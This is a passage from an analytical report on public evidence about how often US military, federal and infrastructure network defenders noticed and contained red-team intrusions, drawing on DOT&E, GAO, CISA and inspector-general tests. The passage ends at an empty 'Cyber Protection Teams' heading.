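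The COVID-19 pandemic cut the number of assessments to 33 in fiscal 2020, although the persistent red teams kept working remotely. DOT&E listed how quickly defenders detected intrusions among the subjects it assessed, but its published highlights cover others, such as the security of remote work and new network designs.

In fiscal 2021, DOT&E reviewed a longer period of exercises, from fiscal 2014 to 2020, for strengths, deficiencies and trends. It found that defenders had particular difficulty detecting attackers who had entered the network and were moving through it toward their objective. This agrees with the findings of 2011, 2016 and 2017. DOT&E did not repeat in its public account that detection was improving, so the three extra years neither confirm nor refute the earlier trend.

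The next year's results were among the best of the whole series, though not necessarily for detection. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* chapter for fiscal 2022 reported that at two or more combatant commands, red teams could not break into the headquarters networks, or could not move around in them when given access. Starting a red team inside the network tests the inner defences without the outer ones. But DOT&E credited the commands' staffs with hardening the networks, so good settings rather than alert people may have stopped the red teams. A red team that cannot move also gives defenders less to notice.

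DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* chapter for fiscal 2023 covers assessments of nine combatant commands and four armed services. At several of the commands (DOT&E did not say how many), defenders had become better at detecting threats and responding to them quickly, and they stopped the red team before it reached its objectives in more events than in the past. Most of the assessed commands and services had effective outer defences, but their inner defences were often lacking, and red teams that got inside generally succeeded.

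### Is there a trend?

The record suggests that defenders got better at noticing intrusions in the mid-2010s, though probably only modestly. They started from a low level and faced attackers of low or moderate skill. The main evidence is DOT&E's comparison of several years of data, which outsiders cannot check. The yearly descriptions add little because the tests also changed over that period.

Regional defenders, who were largely absent from the exercises in fiscal 2013, took a growing part in 2014 and 2015, and Cyber Protection Teams also became more involved in 2015. Because more of the people responsible for detection took part, the detection rate would probably have risen even if nobody had become better at it. Since the study starts in 2014, this could explain part of the improvement it found. If so, the earlier results would understate how well the military as a whole detected intrusions,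 and the later ones would be more accurate.

The red teams changed too. By fiscal 2019, the skills of several certified teams had declined so far that DOT&E could no longer use them effectively in assessments, and weaker attackers are presumably easier to catch. In fiscal 2018, when the Army's Threat Systems Management Office supported more than 200 events, DOT&E increasingly found that its red team needed extra time to reach its objectives. DOT&E attributed this partly to better defences and partly to a lack of time to prepare the right attacks.

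Meanwhile, DOT&E had begun to lend red teams more advanced tools. In one exercise in fiscal 2015, a red team used software from two outside developers to get past defences that had been blocking it. The persistent operations also gave some red teams more time to work quietly. Both changes should have lowered detection rates, so defenders could have improved somewhat even if the rate stayed stable.

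Better prevention can also raise the detection rate by forcing red teams to use methods that are easier to see. As an invented example, suppose defenders catch 10% of intrusions that use tools already on the network and 50% of those that use unauthorised tools. If red teams need unauthorised tools in a fifth of intrusions, defenders catch 18% overall. If tighter controls raise that share to three fifths, defenders catch 34%, even though they are no better at detecting either kind of tool. DOT&E did find a large difference in detection between the two kinds, and it recommended restricting access to administrators' tools partly for this reason. The gain would shrink if attackers found a way to keep using tools already on the network.

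The effect of the exercise rules is harder to judge. Exercise planners usually let red teams steal information but limited what they could disrupt, and DOT&E saw these limits ease somewhat over the years. A crashed system is easier to notice than a copied file, but participants in 2012 mistook such disruptions for ordinary faults, so allowing more of them might not lead to many more detections.

DOT&E's choice of commands may also have biased the results towards improvement. For fiscal 2016 it planned to focus on commands that were willing to allow realistic attacks and commit to assessment plans covering several years. Those commands may well have cared more about cyber defence than others. They also got advice after every assessment, and in 2023 DOT&E observed that commands almost always did better in later assessments. Improvement at commands that DOT&E tests repeatedly is good evidence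 that testing and fixing problems works, but weaker evidence about networks that red teams seldom test.

Red teams so rarely imitated the most capable attackers that there is hardly any trend to estimate for them. In 2019 no military red team could routinely operate at the level of an advanced state. Two years later DOT&E compared the red teams with what intelligence agencies knew of such attackers, and found that the teams most often lacked time on the network, tools, techniques, realistic rules and a plan for a coherent campaign. In fiscal 2022, more than ten years after the Joint Chiefs ordered realistic cyber attacks in major exercises, the attacks in most exercises were still well below the level DOT&E expected from an advanced adversary.

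## How often did anyone notice attacks on weapon systems under test?

Combatant command exercises mostly tested headquarters networks, while weapons go through separate cyber tests. The main public account of whether anyone noticed the attacks in those tests is GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), an audit for the Senate Armed Services Committee. GAO found that between 2012 and 2017 red teams took control of weapon systems with fairly simple tools and largely went undetected. It did not publish a detection rate, and the cases it describes are not enough to calculate one.

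### What GAO read

GAO read test reports on selected weapon systems, including at least one programme from each armed service and a mix of types, such as aircraft, ships and communication systems. The tests came late in development, when the programmes could still fix what the testers found. GAO also interviewed staff from nine major programmes, also chosen for variety. It did not name any of the programmes.

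Readers can't calculate a detection rate from GAO's findings because GAO gave neither the number of tests nor the number of detections. It did not say how many reports it read, and it described its findings with words such as "some" and "multiple". For example, it said defenders detected nothing in "some" assessments. If "some" meant four, that would be 10% of 40 reports but 40% of 10. Even an exact count would describe only GAO's selection, which was not random. GAO also left out details that might identify a weapon, so readers can't tell whether two of its cases come from the same test.

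"Largely undetected" is therefore GAO's overall judgement of the reports it read. It is good evidence that detection was the exception in that group, but much weaker evidence about other weapons or weapons today. GAO expected the results to reflect how the Defense Department worked before it began tightening its policies in 2014.

The red teams' techniques were not especially sophisticated. On the department's scale, they ranged from "nascent", the level of somebody with little or no organised cyber capability, to "moderate", the level of an attacker who can use customised malicious software. In one test, the red team took control using vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment, of which the programme had fixed only 1 of 20.

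### Attacks that nobody recognised

The red team operated for several weeks in one of the assessments where no one detected it. Defense officials told GAO that most tests last from a few days to a few weeks, so the operators in this one probably had more time than usual to notice an attack.

Another red team was deliberately "noisy", making no attempt to hide, and still nobody discovered it. This is stronger evidence of weak detection, because stealth cannot explain the result. Lawfare's *Summary* of the audit describes the two cases as one team that stayed undetected for weeks even after it became noisy, but GAO reported them separately and did not say how long the noisy test lasted.

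GAO also cited multiple test reports in which the system logged what the red team did, but the operators did not review the logs. One system had no written procedure for reviewing its logs.

In some tests, intrusion-detection software correctly identified the red team's activity as suspicious, but the users did not know about it. In another test, the users could see the warning, but it was always red and they had learned to ignore it. A tester who counted alerts would record every attack on this system as detected, but users could not tell from the warning whether anyone was attacking.

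One red team rebooted a system to imitate an attack that puts it out of action, and the weapon briefly could not do its job. The operators did not suspect an attack, because the system often crashed for no apparent reason. Staff in the 2012 command exercises had made the same mistake. The mistake is understandable, because if a system crashes nine times a month on its own and an attacker causes one more crash, operators would have to investigate all ten to find the hostile one. Making the system more reliable would make such an attack easier to recognise, even without added security software.

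Some attacks were visible to the people using the system. One red team displayed a message on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue, though GAO did not say how the users reacted. Another took over the operators' terminals and could see their screens in real time. A real attacker with that access might notice when the operators became suspicious.

Multiple red teams were able to copy, change or delete data, and one downloaded 100 gigabytes. GAO presented this as a failure to keep the red team out. It did not say what the data were, how long the download took or whether anyone noticed, so the case is not a confirmed failure of detection. The defenders' chances of catching such a download would depend heavily on the connection speed. Copying 100 gigabytes takes about 13 minutes at one gigabit per second and about 22 hours at 10 megabits per second. Somebody who checked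 the traffic once a day might catch the slow download in progress, but would almost certainly be too late for the fast one.

Red teams could also take over a weapon quickly. In one test, two people needed an hour to get in and a day to gain full control, so the defenders had about a day to notice them and stop them. A Pentagon test official told GAO that the time a red team needs is a poor measure of security, because a determined adversary could spend months or years trying to get in.

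### What operators did once they knew

In multiple tests, the operators did not respond because they were unaware of the attack. The testers also had to assess how well operators could respond and recover, so when nobody detected an attack, the testers told the operators about it.

When testers warn operators about an attack, the test measures only how people react, as with a white card, although here the red team has actually carried out the attack. An operator who disconnects a machine ten minutes after the warning has responded in ten minutes but has not detected the attack. Anyone using the results to judge detection has to separate these responses from the ones operators began without a warning.

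GAO gave one clear example of operators who recognised an attack without help. They identified the red team's attempts to break in and tried to block them, but the red team easily got around these measures. Under the Pentagon's 2014 test procedures, this would count as both a detection and a response, although the operators did not stop the attack.

In another test, the red team compromised a weapon system and the operators needed outside help to restore it. GAO did not say who helped or how long the repair took. Help might take much longer to reach a ship at sea than it did in the test.

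Some programme officials dismissed test results as unrealistic. One reason they gave was that the testers had more information and access than an adversary would. Even if they were right, those advantages would mainly have made it easier for the red team to get in, and would not explain why operators ignored a warning or left logs unread.

### Why attacks on weapons are harder to notice

An office network usually has staff who look for intruders. The people using a weapon are flying an aircraft or watching a radar screen, and they may see an attack only as an equipment fault. To recognise it, they have to notice that something is wrong and work out that an attacker caused it. A briefing from the Defense Department's cybersecurity information centre, CSIAC (2025), treats these as separate abilities to test. A system should let people detect anomalies caused by cyber attacks and determine the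 cause, including any wrong settings or design flaws. The operators whose system the red team rebooted saw the anomaly but got its cause wrong.

Weapons may also lack sensors that would help defenders notice an attack. According to GAO, the department concentrated on protecting its networks and ordinary information systems until around 2014, and many weapon programmes began without high-level cybersecurity requirements. Their designers presumably had little reason to build in alarms for intruders. Many weapons also contain industrial control systems, which on a ship may run the engines and fire suppression. Manufacturers designed these systems for trusted environments, often without security controls. Programme offices do not always know which ones their weapons contain, which makes it hard for defenders to monitor them.

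Someone who monitors only a weapon's network connection will miss attacks through other routes, such as radio and radar receivers or a USB stick. One system GAO reviewed kept out remote attackers satisfactorily, but not insiders or "near-siders" (unauthorised people who can physically reach the system, such as visitors touring a ship).

Adding monitoring to a finished weapon is harder than adding it to an office network. Just scanning some systems made parts of them shut down, and in one case the testers had to stop for safety reasons. Officials from one programme said they were supposed to install security patches within 21 days of release, but that fully testing a patch could take months because a change to one component can affect others. New monitoring software would probably need similar testing.

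Secrecy makes it harder for operators and defenders to know what to look for. Some lack the clearance to see information about threats to their own systems or the systems' vulnerabilities. Some Navy ships have no facilities to receive or store highly classified information, so a warning about a new method of attack might not reach the crew until they return to port.

Operators who suspect an attack on a weapon system have fewer ways to respond than office staff, who can often shut a computer down and restart it while they look for the problem. A pilot in flight cannot safely do that with the aircraft's systems, so the pilot needs to be much surer that there is an attack before acting.

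Because the operators are so important, the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force (OPTEVFOR) requires tests to include them, along with the system's technicians, in a setting that represents real operations (*Cyber Survivability Test and Evaluation Handbook*, 2025). Laboratory tests are a poor substitute, partly because it is very hard to make people react there as they would in service.

But operators also get plenty of warning before the Navy's tests. About 30 days beforehand, testers visit the ship or site, brief the staff, and work out where to plug in their equipment and run their cables. For now the force's own red team can test only on site, although it can bring in other teams for remote attacks. Crews that have met the red team may therefore notice more attacks than they would in service.

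The Navy also rates detection and response together, as a system's ability to "mitigate" an attack. A poor rating alone doesn't show whether the crew missed the attack or saw it but couldn't stop it.

### Results since 2018

The military now tests many more weapons for cybersecurity, but the public has learned little about detection in those tests. In fiscal 2018 DOT&E monitored more than 70 such tests across 38 programmes, its highest number up to then. It listed the programmes, including the F-35 fighter and the P-8A patrol aircraft, but did not say in which tests anyone noticed the red team. It reported that the common factor in successful defences, in both weapon tests and command exercises, was a knowledgeable cyber operator with adequate tools, but it did not say how many defences succeeded. DOT&E (2019) counted more than 60 tests in the following year.

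In fiscal 2018, DOT&E also made preliminary assessments of several decades-old systems that many people believed were safe from modern attacks. It found later technology updates that could give an attacker a way in. These updates were outside the original design and security plan, so the original security measures may well not cover the openings.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021), published three years after its first audit, found that selected weapon programmes had done or planned more cyber testing during development than earlier ones. However, of the five programmes whose contracts it examined, three had no cybersecurity requirements in their contracts when the government awarded them. Contractors are responsible only for what the contract specifies, so a programme that needs useful logs and alerts has to require them in the contract. The Army issued guidance on contract cybersecurity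 requirements in 2022. In May 2026, Navy officials said they expected to finish theirs, for the Navy and the Marine Corps, by the end of fiscal 2028.

Results for individual weapons are hard to obtain even when the tests are public. The Navy's Zumwalt-class destroyer went through cyber tests from November 2022 to March 2023, according to Defence Blog's *US Navy evaluates Zumwalt destroyer’s combat readiness*. The tests covered the ship's industrial control systems and computer networks. DOT&E judged the tests adequate but classified its assessment of the ship's ability to survive cyber attacks, so the public doesn't know how well the ship or its crew did.

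Cyber Command uses a collection of systems called the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture for its own operations. In its report for fiscal 2025, DOT&E did not have enough data to evaluate whether the architecture would keep working under cyber attack. It said that Cyber Command needed to test regularly and invest in the facilities to do so.

In February 2025, a new Defense Department guidebook replaced the 2018 procedures for these tests. According to OPTEVFOR, it specifies data that testers must collect in adversarial assessments by red teams.

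Three months later, the defense secretary ordered DOT&E to cut its staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts had left the office less able to oversee tests of the 173 weapon programmes on its list. Some of the remaining staff had to take on more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and a halt to work on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. Staff told GAO that the cuts made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. Those shortcomings could easily include an inability to notice attacks, because a crew that misses every intrusion has no reason to report a problem.

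## How did civilian agencies and infrastructure operators do?

CISA has published three accounts of red-team tests detailed enough to show what the defenders noticed, who noticed it and sometimes when. One test was at a federal agency, which had no warning, and two were at critical infrastructure operators that had asked for them. The red team took over the Windows domain in all three. Inspectors general have also run tests, including one that simulated more than 100 data thefts.

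### A federal agency that found part of the break-in

CISA wrote in its summary of the 2023 test that the agency's network defenders did not detect the red team before it came forward. That matches what happened on the agency's Windows network, but on the Solaris network, staff outside the security operations centre had noticed something.

The Solaris administrators spent weeks looking into odd traffic. They searched for the red team's files, recorded outgoing connections and scanned the outside server that relayed the red team's commands. But they did this on machines the red team controlled, so the team could watch them. The red team reinstalled its software elsewhere, switched to a new relay server and continued operating.

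The agency's forensics team also wrote an incident report on the Solaris break-in. The report covered how the red team got in but not how it spread or kept its access, and it left out the administrators' investigation. CISA did not say when or why the team wrote it. The red team's tip about the unpatched server may have prompted it, in which case the agency discovered little by itself.

A tester could therefore score the result on the Solaris network as either a detected break-in or an undetected campaign. The campaign matters more here because the red team kept its access to sensitive databases and web applications for months.

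On the Windows network, the agency's security software detected and quarantined several of the red team's tools, including the program in the phishing email that gave the team its first foothold. The quarantine did not end the intrusion, presumably because the team had already loaded a more capable program into the computer's memory. The staff did not notice the team. The alerts could have warned them at the very start, but checking alerts was not always part of the daily routine.

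The agency's tools also failed to flag 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic that a bug in one of the red team's programs caused in a single afternoon. Spread over five hours, that is about 3.6 megabits per second, roughly the rate of a video stream, so the volume alone would not stand out on a large network. Later the team changed the firewall rules on a domain controller (a server that runs the Windows domain) while trying to reach partner organisations. The monitoring software missed both the change and its reversal.

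The red team had been on the Windows network for five months when it came forward, so five months is only a minimum for how long it could have stayed. Some of the evidence had probably expired by then. The agency kept logs for only 60 to 90 days, so those from at least the first two months would normally have been gone, and it kept quarantined files for only 30 days.

Even with the red team's help, the defenders found only part of the intrusion at first. They wrote detection rules based on one of the team's programs, which uncovered several similar copies but none of the six other kinds of remote-control software the team was using. The staff later began reviewing alerts every day, which let them spot new attempts at lateral movement. CISA also reported faster responses to known techniques but gave no figures.

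### An infrastructure operator that missed the red team

The operator that CISA (2023) tested over three months in 2022 was a large organisation with sites across the United States. CISA considered its cybersecurity mature. The red team found no easy way in through more than three million internet addresses, and it could not crack the password of any of the 610 service accounts (accounts that programs use to log in without a person) it tried. The operator also paid for regular penetration tests and fixed the problems they found.

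The red team sent tailored emails to seven employees, two of whom ran a hidden program. A later round of emails gave the red team lasting access, which it used to take over the domain and spread to machines at six sites. It also took over the system that managed employees' devices, which gave it full control of every workstation connected to it.

The red team tried to stay hidden during this phase, and it received no deconfliction requests or other signs that anyone had noticed it. CISA listed ten kinds of higher-risk activity that gave the defenders a chance to detect it, such as forged login tickets, accounts in unusual places and odd outgoing connections.

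The operator's staff had asked the red team to reach two sensitive business systems, but the team reached neither. One required a second proof of identity, which the team did not have. The team had a plan for reaching the other that CISA thought would probably work, but this phase of the test ended before the team could carry it out. The identity check protected the first system even though the operator did not know anybody was attacking it. An intruder with no deadline would have had time to look for a way around that check and to try the plan for the second system.

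### An infrastructure operator that hunted the red team

The defenders did much better in another test of about three months. After a tip from CISA, the operator's staff found much of the red team's activity on their Linux machines and removed most of its access, according to CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (November 2024).

The defenders had missed an earlier chance to detect the red team, which first emailed 13 employees, one of whom ran two malicious files. A security product the red team did not know about stopped both files and raised an alert, but nobody read it. If someone had, the defenders would have known before the red team got in that an attacker was targeting them.

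The red team then found a web shell on a public server. A web shell is a hidden page through which an outsider can run commands, and this one was probably a leftover from an earlier programme in which the operator let outsiders look for flaws. CISA considered the opening so dangerous that it sent the operator an official warning. What followed was roughly this:

- The defenders took the website off the public internet but left the server running, and began to look for intruders.
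- A week later, they worked out that somebody had used the web shell to enter the internal network, and declared an incident.
- Over several weeks they cut off the red team's access until it had working software on only four machines.
- The red team and the operator's trusted agents then told the defenders to stand down, so that the test could continue. From then on the defenders were to report what they saw without blocking it.

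Meanwhile, the red team had access to several Linux servers within a week of getting in and controlled a Windows domain controller after about two weeks. The defenders had probably only just declared the incident by then, though CISA did not date their steps precisely.

One of the Linux detections is the best in the three CISA tests. The red team had found a powerful digital key on a server that managed other machines, and used it to get into six sensitive systems. The defenders noticed the key being used at unusual times and for unusual lengths of time. To do this they had to know how the key was normally used, but did not have to recognise any particular malicious program. They were slow, however, and the trusted agents did not raise the discovery with the red team until a week after the team had sent them screenshots to prove it was in.

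Stopping a real intruder at that point would have required the operator to shut down the server, and hundreds of systems would have stopped working, including some of the sensitive ones. The test could not show whether the managers would have agreed to that, or how long they would have taken to decide.

On the Windows side, the defenders missed most of what the red team did. The team also went unnoticed throughout the test on some of the operator's old machines, which had no security software. The team never reached the network that ran the industrial equipment, but it gained access to a screen that staff used to monitor the equipment's status and alarms.

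CISA's warning makes the result hard to score. The operator's security staff had reported the underlying flaw earlier, but they did not know about the web shell, and there is no sign that they would have found the intruder without help. However, the warning covered only how the red team got in. The defenders traced it through the rest of the network themselves, well enough that the red team spent much of its time rebuilding its access.

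### Thirteen attacks staged to get a reaction

Near the end of both operator tests, the red team stopped hiding and carried out 13 attacks meant to provoke a response. The attacks were nearly the same in both tests, so the table compares the tests attack by attack.

| Staged attack | Reaction in the 2022 test | Reaction in the test published in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scan of internal machines | none | none to the scan itself |
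| Mass query of accounts and computers | staff isolated the machine and sent it for forensic analysis | staff identified the tool and temporarily blocked one of the red team's domains |
| Sending out 1 GB of mock sensitive data | none | first try probably blocked by a proxy; second succeeded, and staff reacted hours later |
| Unencrypted connection from a workstation to the outside | none | staff blocked it but apparently did not identify the workstation |
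| Locking several administrators' accounts | none | accounts reopened automatically |
| New local administrator on a workstation | none | software removed the account's extra rights |
| New local administrator on a server | none | software removed the account's extra rights |
| New domain administrator | none | none, because the alert was switched off |
| Spread from workstation to workstation | none | none |
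| Spread from workstation to domain controller | none | none |
| Unencrypted connection from a domain controller to the outside | none | none |
| Well-known malicious file on a domain controller | antivirus software removed it | security software removed it |
| Simulated ransomware | four users reported it | two of nine users reported it, and staff found every affected machine |

In the 2022 test, people reacted to 2 of the 13 attacks (15%), software alone dealt with 1, and 10 got no reaction. In the later test, people reacted to 4 of 13 (31%), software alone reacted to 4, and 5 got no effective reaction at the first attempt.

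The operator with the higher share was not necessarily better at detection, since its defenders already knew that a red team was in their network. With only 13 attacks, its two extra detections could also be due to chance. Its true share may be even higher, though, because the red team could not see everything the defenders did in response.

Both shares probably overstate how often the same defenders would notice a careful intruder, because the red team wanted them to notice these attacks. In the 2022 test, the defenders apparently recognised nothing while the red team was hiding. Ransomware is also a special case because it displays a message on the victim's screen. Users noticed it in both tests, though seven of the nine in the later test didn't report it.

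CISA was a little too harsh when it wrote in its summary of the 2022 result that the operator failed to detect the red team even when the team tried to trigger a response. CISA's own list shows that staff isolated a machine and users reported the ransomware. Elsewhere in the advisory, CISA says more accurately that most of the staged attacks got no response.

The simulated data theft is the most informative of the 13 because it shows how an operator's defences worked against an intruder who was already inside. In the 2022 test, nobody reacted when the gigabyte left the network. In the later test, a proxy (a server that passes on employees' internet traffic) probably stopped the first attempt, so the red team sent the data in blocks of 100 megabytes. Hours later, the defenders blocked the domain it had used and removed its access to the machine, but by then the red team had all the data.

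### Alerts and thefts at the Interior Department

The Interior Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) has tested the department repeatedly, with very different results. For *Interior Incident Response Program Calls for Improvement* (2018), OIG staff spent four weeks in early 2017 simulating attacks from inside the department's network of more than 170,000 devices.

One harmless test set off hundreds of thousands of alerts in a central monitoring tool. The department's incident staff did not look at them for two weeks, and reacted only when a different tool raised fewer than 20 alerts about the same test. They told the inspectors that the first tool's alerts had not been significant enough to investigate.

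The response to simulated ransomware was slower. On 27 February the inspectors began to download a real ransomware file that 45 of 58 antivirus tools could identify. US-CERT, the federal government's computer emergency team, noticed the activity on 22 March. The department's staff first acknowledged an alert on 23 March, but wrongly thought their tools had blocked everything. The inspectors say this was 26 days after testing began, although the dates they give are 24 days apart. US-CERT warned the department on 28 March, and the department opened its first ticket that day, 29 days after the downloads began.

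The inspectors also copied documents containing between 10 and 10,000 made-up names, credit card numbers and social security numbers out of the department's network. The department's staff noticed none of these thefts, but the inspectors did not publish how many they attempted. The department's data loss prevention software logged transfers of 100 or more entries over ordinary web and file-transfer connections, but the department had set it to let everything through. The software recorded nothing when the inspectors disguised the transfers as other traffic.

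A contractor, the telecoms company Verizon, did better in one case. A tool it ran detected one of the inspectors' tests using Tor, a browser that hides the sites a user visits, and Verizon promptly contacted the department. The department emailed the bureau concerned but opened no ticket. Most of the other Tor tests went unnoticed.

During the tests, the inspectors' network monitoring equipment also detected a real infection. A workstation at the US Geological Survey, a bureau of the department, was trying to contact servers in Russia known to control malicious software. The department's central tools had logged warning signs from the machine, but nobody had told the bureau, so the department's failure to act on alerts was not limited to the tests.

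In October 2014, real attackers moved from the Office of Personnel Management's network into personnel systems in an Interior Department data centre. Nobody detected them until April 2015, about six months later. CISA's red team was still hidden from security staff at the agency it was testing after five months. This rough comparison suggests that such a long stay was realistic.

The inspectors also attacked the department's wireless networks and reported that neither the IT staff nor the security guards noticed, according to The Hill's *Interior Department watchdog ‘highly successful’ at hacking agency’s networks*. The department told CyberScoop that it had largely dealt with the inspectors' recommendations before they were published.

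The Interior Department's defenders did much better against attacks from the internet. Between May and November 2021, inspectors scanned and attacked the public-facing systems in the department's own data centres. Interior Department OIG's *The U.S. Department of the Interior’s Cyber Threat Detection and Defense Controls* (2022) reports that the IT staff identified the simulated attacks and responded as agreed. This time the inspectors checked the department's incident records, so they had evidence that people, not just tools, had noticed the attacks. They closed the evaluation without recommendations.

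That is the best detection result from any of these civilian tests, but the task was fairly easy. The inspectors tested widely and did not imitate an attacker who concentrates on one target for a long time. They again gave no count of attacks. Nextgov's *Interior’s Cyber Threat Detection and Defenses are Sufficient, OIG Finds* (2022) describes the department's defences in general as sufficient, but the inspectors were satisfied with one set of tests and gave no general verdict.

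Their next published test had a very different result. In an evaluation that ran from March 2022 to June 2023, the inspectors spent a week trying to steal made-up records from a copy of an important cloud system. The original held personal details of tens of thousands of federal employees, and the copy had the same security controls. The inspectors started on a computer inside the system, with an ordinary account and no special software, so the test measured only whether anyone would notice or stop the data leaving.

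Interior Department OIG's *The U.S. Department of the Interior Needs To Better Protect Data* (2024) reports that inspectors tried to steal data more than 100 times, and that the department's software blocked none of the attempts and its analysts recognised none. This is the clearest detection rate in the civilian tests. It is also better evidence than a lack of deconfliction requests, because the inspectors watched the department's logs and incident records as they worked. The department was free to react, since the rules allowed it to cut off the inspectors' computer.

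In the last attempt, the inspectors dropped their evasive tactics to set off an alarm, and copied out a gigabyte of data. Over the week, they took more than 30 million fake records. They described using sets of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 records, and even a hundred or so of the largest sets would total only about a million. Most of the records therefore probably left in the last attempt, which the department should have found easiest to catch.

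But the attempts all tested the same controls on one system, so they were not independent. The result is strong evidence that this system had no working alarm for stolen data, but much weaker evidence about the department's hundred or so other cloud systems. The department had never run the required tests of these controls in the years since the system moved to the cloud.

The inspectors also tried dozens of times to connect from the same system to sites known to control malicious software, and either the department or CISA blocked every attempt. Lists of known bad addresses can stop such connections, but they do not help when a thief sends data to an unlisted address, such as the inspectors' own cloud storage.

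The 2021 and cloud results are compatible because a department can be good at noticing attacks on its websites and still miss data theft by someone already inside. In 2021, the inspectors attacked from outside, where the department expected trouble, while in the cloud test they were already inside and only sent data out.

The department agreed to add stricter rules against data theft by December 2024. The inspectors said they would consider the problem fixed only after the controls passed a new test.

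### Health and Human Services

The Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has also tested detection. Its *Summary Report for Office of Inspector General Penetration Testing* covers attacks on eight of the department's divisions, carried out partly to see whether the divisions could detect attacks and respond properly. HHS OIG concluded that the divisions needed to get better at both detecting and preventing certain attacks. It restricted the full report to official use, so the public cannot see how many attacks the divisions noticed.

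From 2020 to 2022, the HHS inspectors and a contractor tested the systems that ten states and territories used for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. They attacked the systems through the internet and sent test phishing emails to some employees. HHS OIG's *Summary Report of Prior Office of Inspector General Penetration Tests* (2025) says the states detected and responded effectively to "some" of the attacks. The inspectors thought an attacker would need at least moderate skill to break in.

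As in GAO's audit of weapons, "some" doesn't give a rate. The inspectors sorted their 53 findings by type, and only 3 concerned system monitoring. But each finding is a weakness in security controls, not an attack that the states missed, so one finding about monitoring could represent a single missed attack or dozens.

HHS OIG's *Summary Report of Prior Office of Inspector General Cyber Threat Hunt Audits* describes a third series of audits, in which inspectors searched the networks of eight HHS divisions between 2018 and 2020 for active threats and signs of unnoticed breaches. Such a search can find a real intruder, but it cannot give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many intruders the inspectors also missed.

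### The cases side by side

The table leaves out the wireless tests and the threat hunts. "Noticed" means that a person noticed.

| Test | Length | What the defenders noticed | When | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agency, Solaris network | 5 months before disclosure | the entry and some odd traffic | not published | wrote a limited report; administrators investigated separately |
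| Federal agency, Windows network | 5 months before disclosure | apparently nothing, despite software alerts | after CISA came forward | improved detection with the red team's help |
| Infrastructure operator, 2022 | about 3 months | nothing in the hidden phase; 2 of 13 staged attacks | not published | isolated one machine |
| Infrastructure operator, published 2024 | about 3 months | much of the Linux activity, little on Windows; 4 of 13 staged attacks | declared an incident about a week after first acting on CISA's tip | cut the red team back to four machines |
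| Interior, internal network, 2017 | 4 weeks | a few of the tests; none of the data thefts | from two weeks to a month in the slowest cases | contained one test after two weeks |
| Interior, public-facing systems, 2021 | 6 months | the simulated attacks; no count | not published | responded as agreed |
| Interior, cloud system | 1 week | 0 of more than 100 data thefts | never | nothing |
| HHS, eight divisions | not published | not published | not published | not published |
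| Ten state Medicaid systems, 2020–2022 | not published | "some" attacks | not published | responded effectively to some |

The detections relied heavily on outside help. CISA's warning started the hunt at the infrastructure operator, and US-CERT's warning led to Interior's first ransomware ticket. At the federal agency, the red team pointed out the unpatched server before anyone wrote a report on it. Real intruders do not send such warnings, although third parties sometimes do. In a few cases, defenders clearly noticed hostile activity by themselves, including the unusual use of the key on the Linux network and activity on Interior's public-facing systems in 2021.

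A handful of cases like these can show that defenders sometimes fail, even at an organisation with good security and regular tests, but not how often they fail. CISA chooses which tests to publish, and the organisations differ in almost every respect. An average would also combine single thefts with campaigns that lasted months.

CISA's red teams often gain access to Active Directory, the software behind a Windows domain, and CISA said it rarely finds defenders who can secure and monitor it quickly and effectively. CISA gave no numbers, but its comment covers more than the three published tests. It suggests that the defenders' trouble on Windows networks in those tests was fairly typical of the organisations CISA attacks.

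## Did military defenders who noticed an intruder stop it in time?

Military defenders who noticed an intruder usually did not stop it in time, as far as the public record shows, although by fiscal 2023 they were succeeding more often. Containment means cutting off an intruder's access before the intruder reaches the goal or moves elsewhere. To do this, defenders have to confirm that an alert is real, find every foothold (each machine or account that lets the intruder back in) and close them all while the intruder keeps working. The infrastructure operator that hunted CISA's red team spent weeks on this, and the red team still had access to four machines when the testers told the operator to stop.

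Every step an intruder takes gives defenders another chance to detect him, but to remove him they have to find all his footholds. If they have a 90% chance of finding each foothold, independently of the others, they have about a 59% chance of finding all of them when there are five, and about a 35% chance when there are ten. Real footholds are not independent, because a search that finds one copy of a program will often find the other copies and miss a different program entirely.

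Defenders also have to choose between acting quickly and acting thoroughly. Closing the first foothold at once may warn the intruder and leave other footholds open, but tracing the whole intrusion first gives the intruder more time to spread or reach its goal.

In one exercise in fiscal 2015, defenders identified an intrusion and together shut down the red team's access point, but according to DOT&E the red team had already moved to another foothold.

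### Turbo Challenge 2014

The clearest public success is still Turbo Challenge 2014, in which US Transportation Command kept a red team from affecting its missions. DOT&E credited skilled local defenders and security-conscious users and administrators. The command also reviewed logs automatically, handled incidents effectively, enforced strong passwords and rules for storing them, and hardened its outward-facing servers.

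Strong passwords and hardened servers protect a network before anyone notices an attack. They also help with containment, because they slow the intruder down and give defenders more time to respond. Red teams that year routinely spread through networks with stolen passwords, and a single weak password could give them rapid access, especially if it belonged to an administrator.

DOT&E did not publish how long the defenders took, how many footholds they closed or which of the four practices mattered most. It assessed Turbo Challenge again in fiscal 2015, but its chapter for that year has no separate result for the exercise, so outsiders can't tell whether the command repeated its success.

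The red team may also have stolen information before the defenders stopped it. DOT&E said only that the defenders had thwarted the red team's attempts to affect missions. In the same chapter, DOT&E judged that red-team activity had put at least one mission at high risk in every exercise assessment that year, which would include Turbo Challenge. It named stolen sensitive information as one of the causes.

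### Responses that came too late or caused harm

DOT&E found that elsewhere in fiscal 2014, defenders in many cases responded too slowly to stop an intermediate or advanced attacker from moving to another foothold or gaining more privileges. The red teams had imitated only beginner and intermediate attackers, so the finding about advanced ones must be DOT&E's judgement of what would have happened.

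Some defenders reacted by rebooting the systems they thought the red team had compromised, or by reloading the software. In some phases of the exercise, this cut users off from services they needed for the mission, disrupting the command as an attacker might want to. Reloading could also remove security patches that staff had installed, which left the system easier to break into.

Reloading software can be a sensible way to remove a malicious program if the unit can spare the machine and somebody reinstalls the patches, but it doesn't stop the intruder from using a password they have already stolen. The defenders needed to know which systems the mission could do without, and in what order to restore them. DOT&E found that they often lacked mature, well-rehearsed procedures for combining the parts of their defence.

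### Cyber Protection Teams

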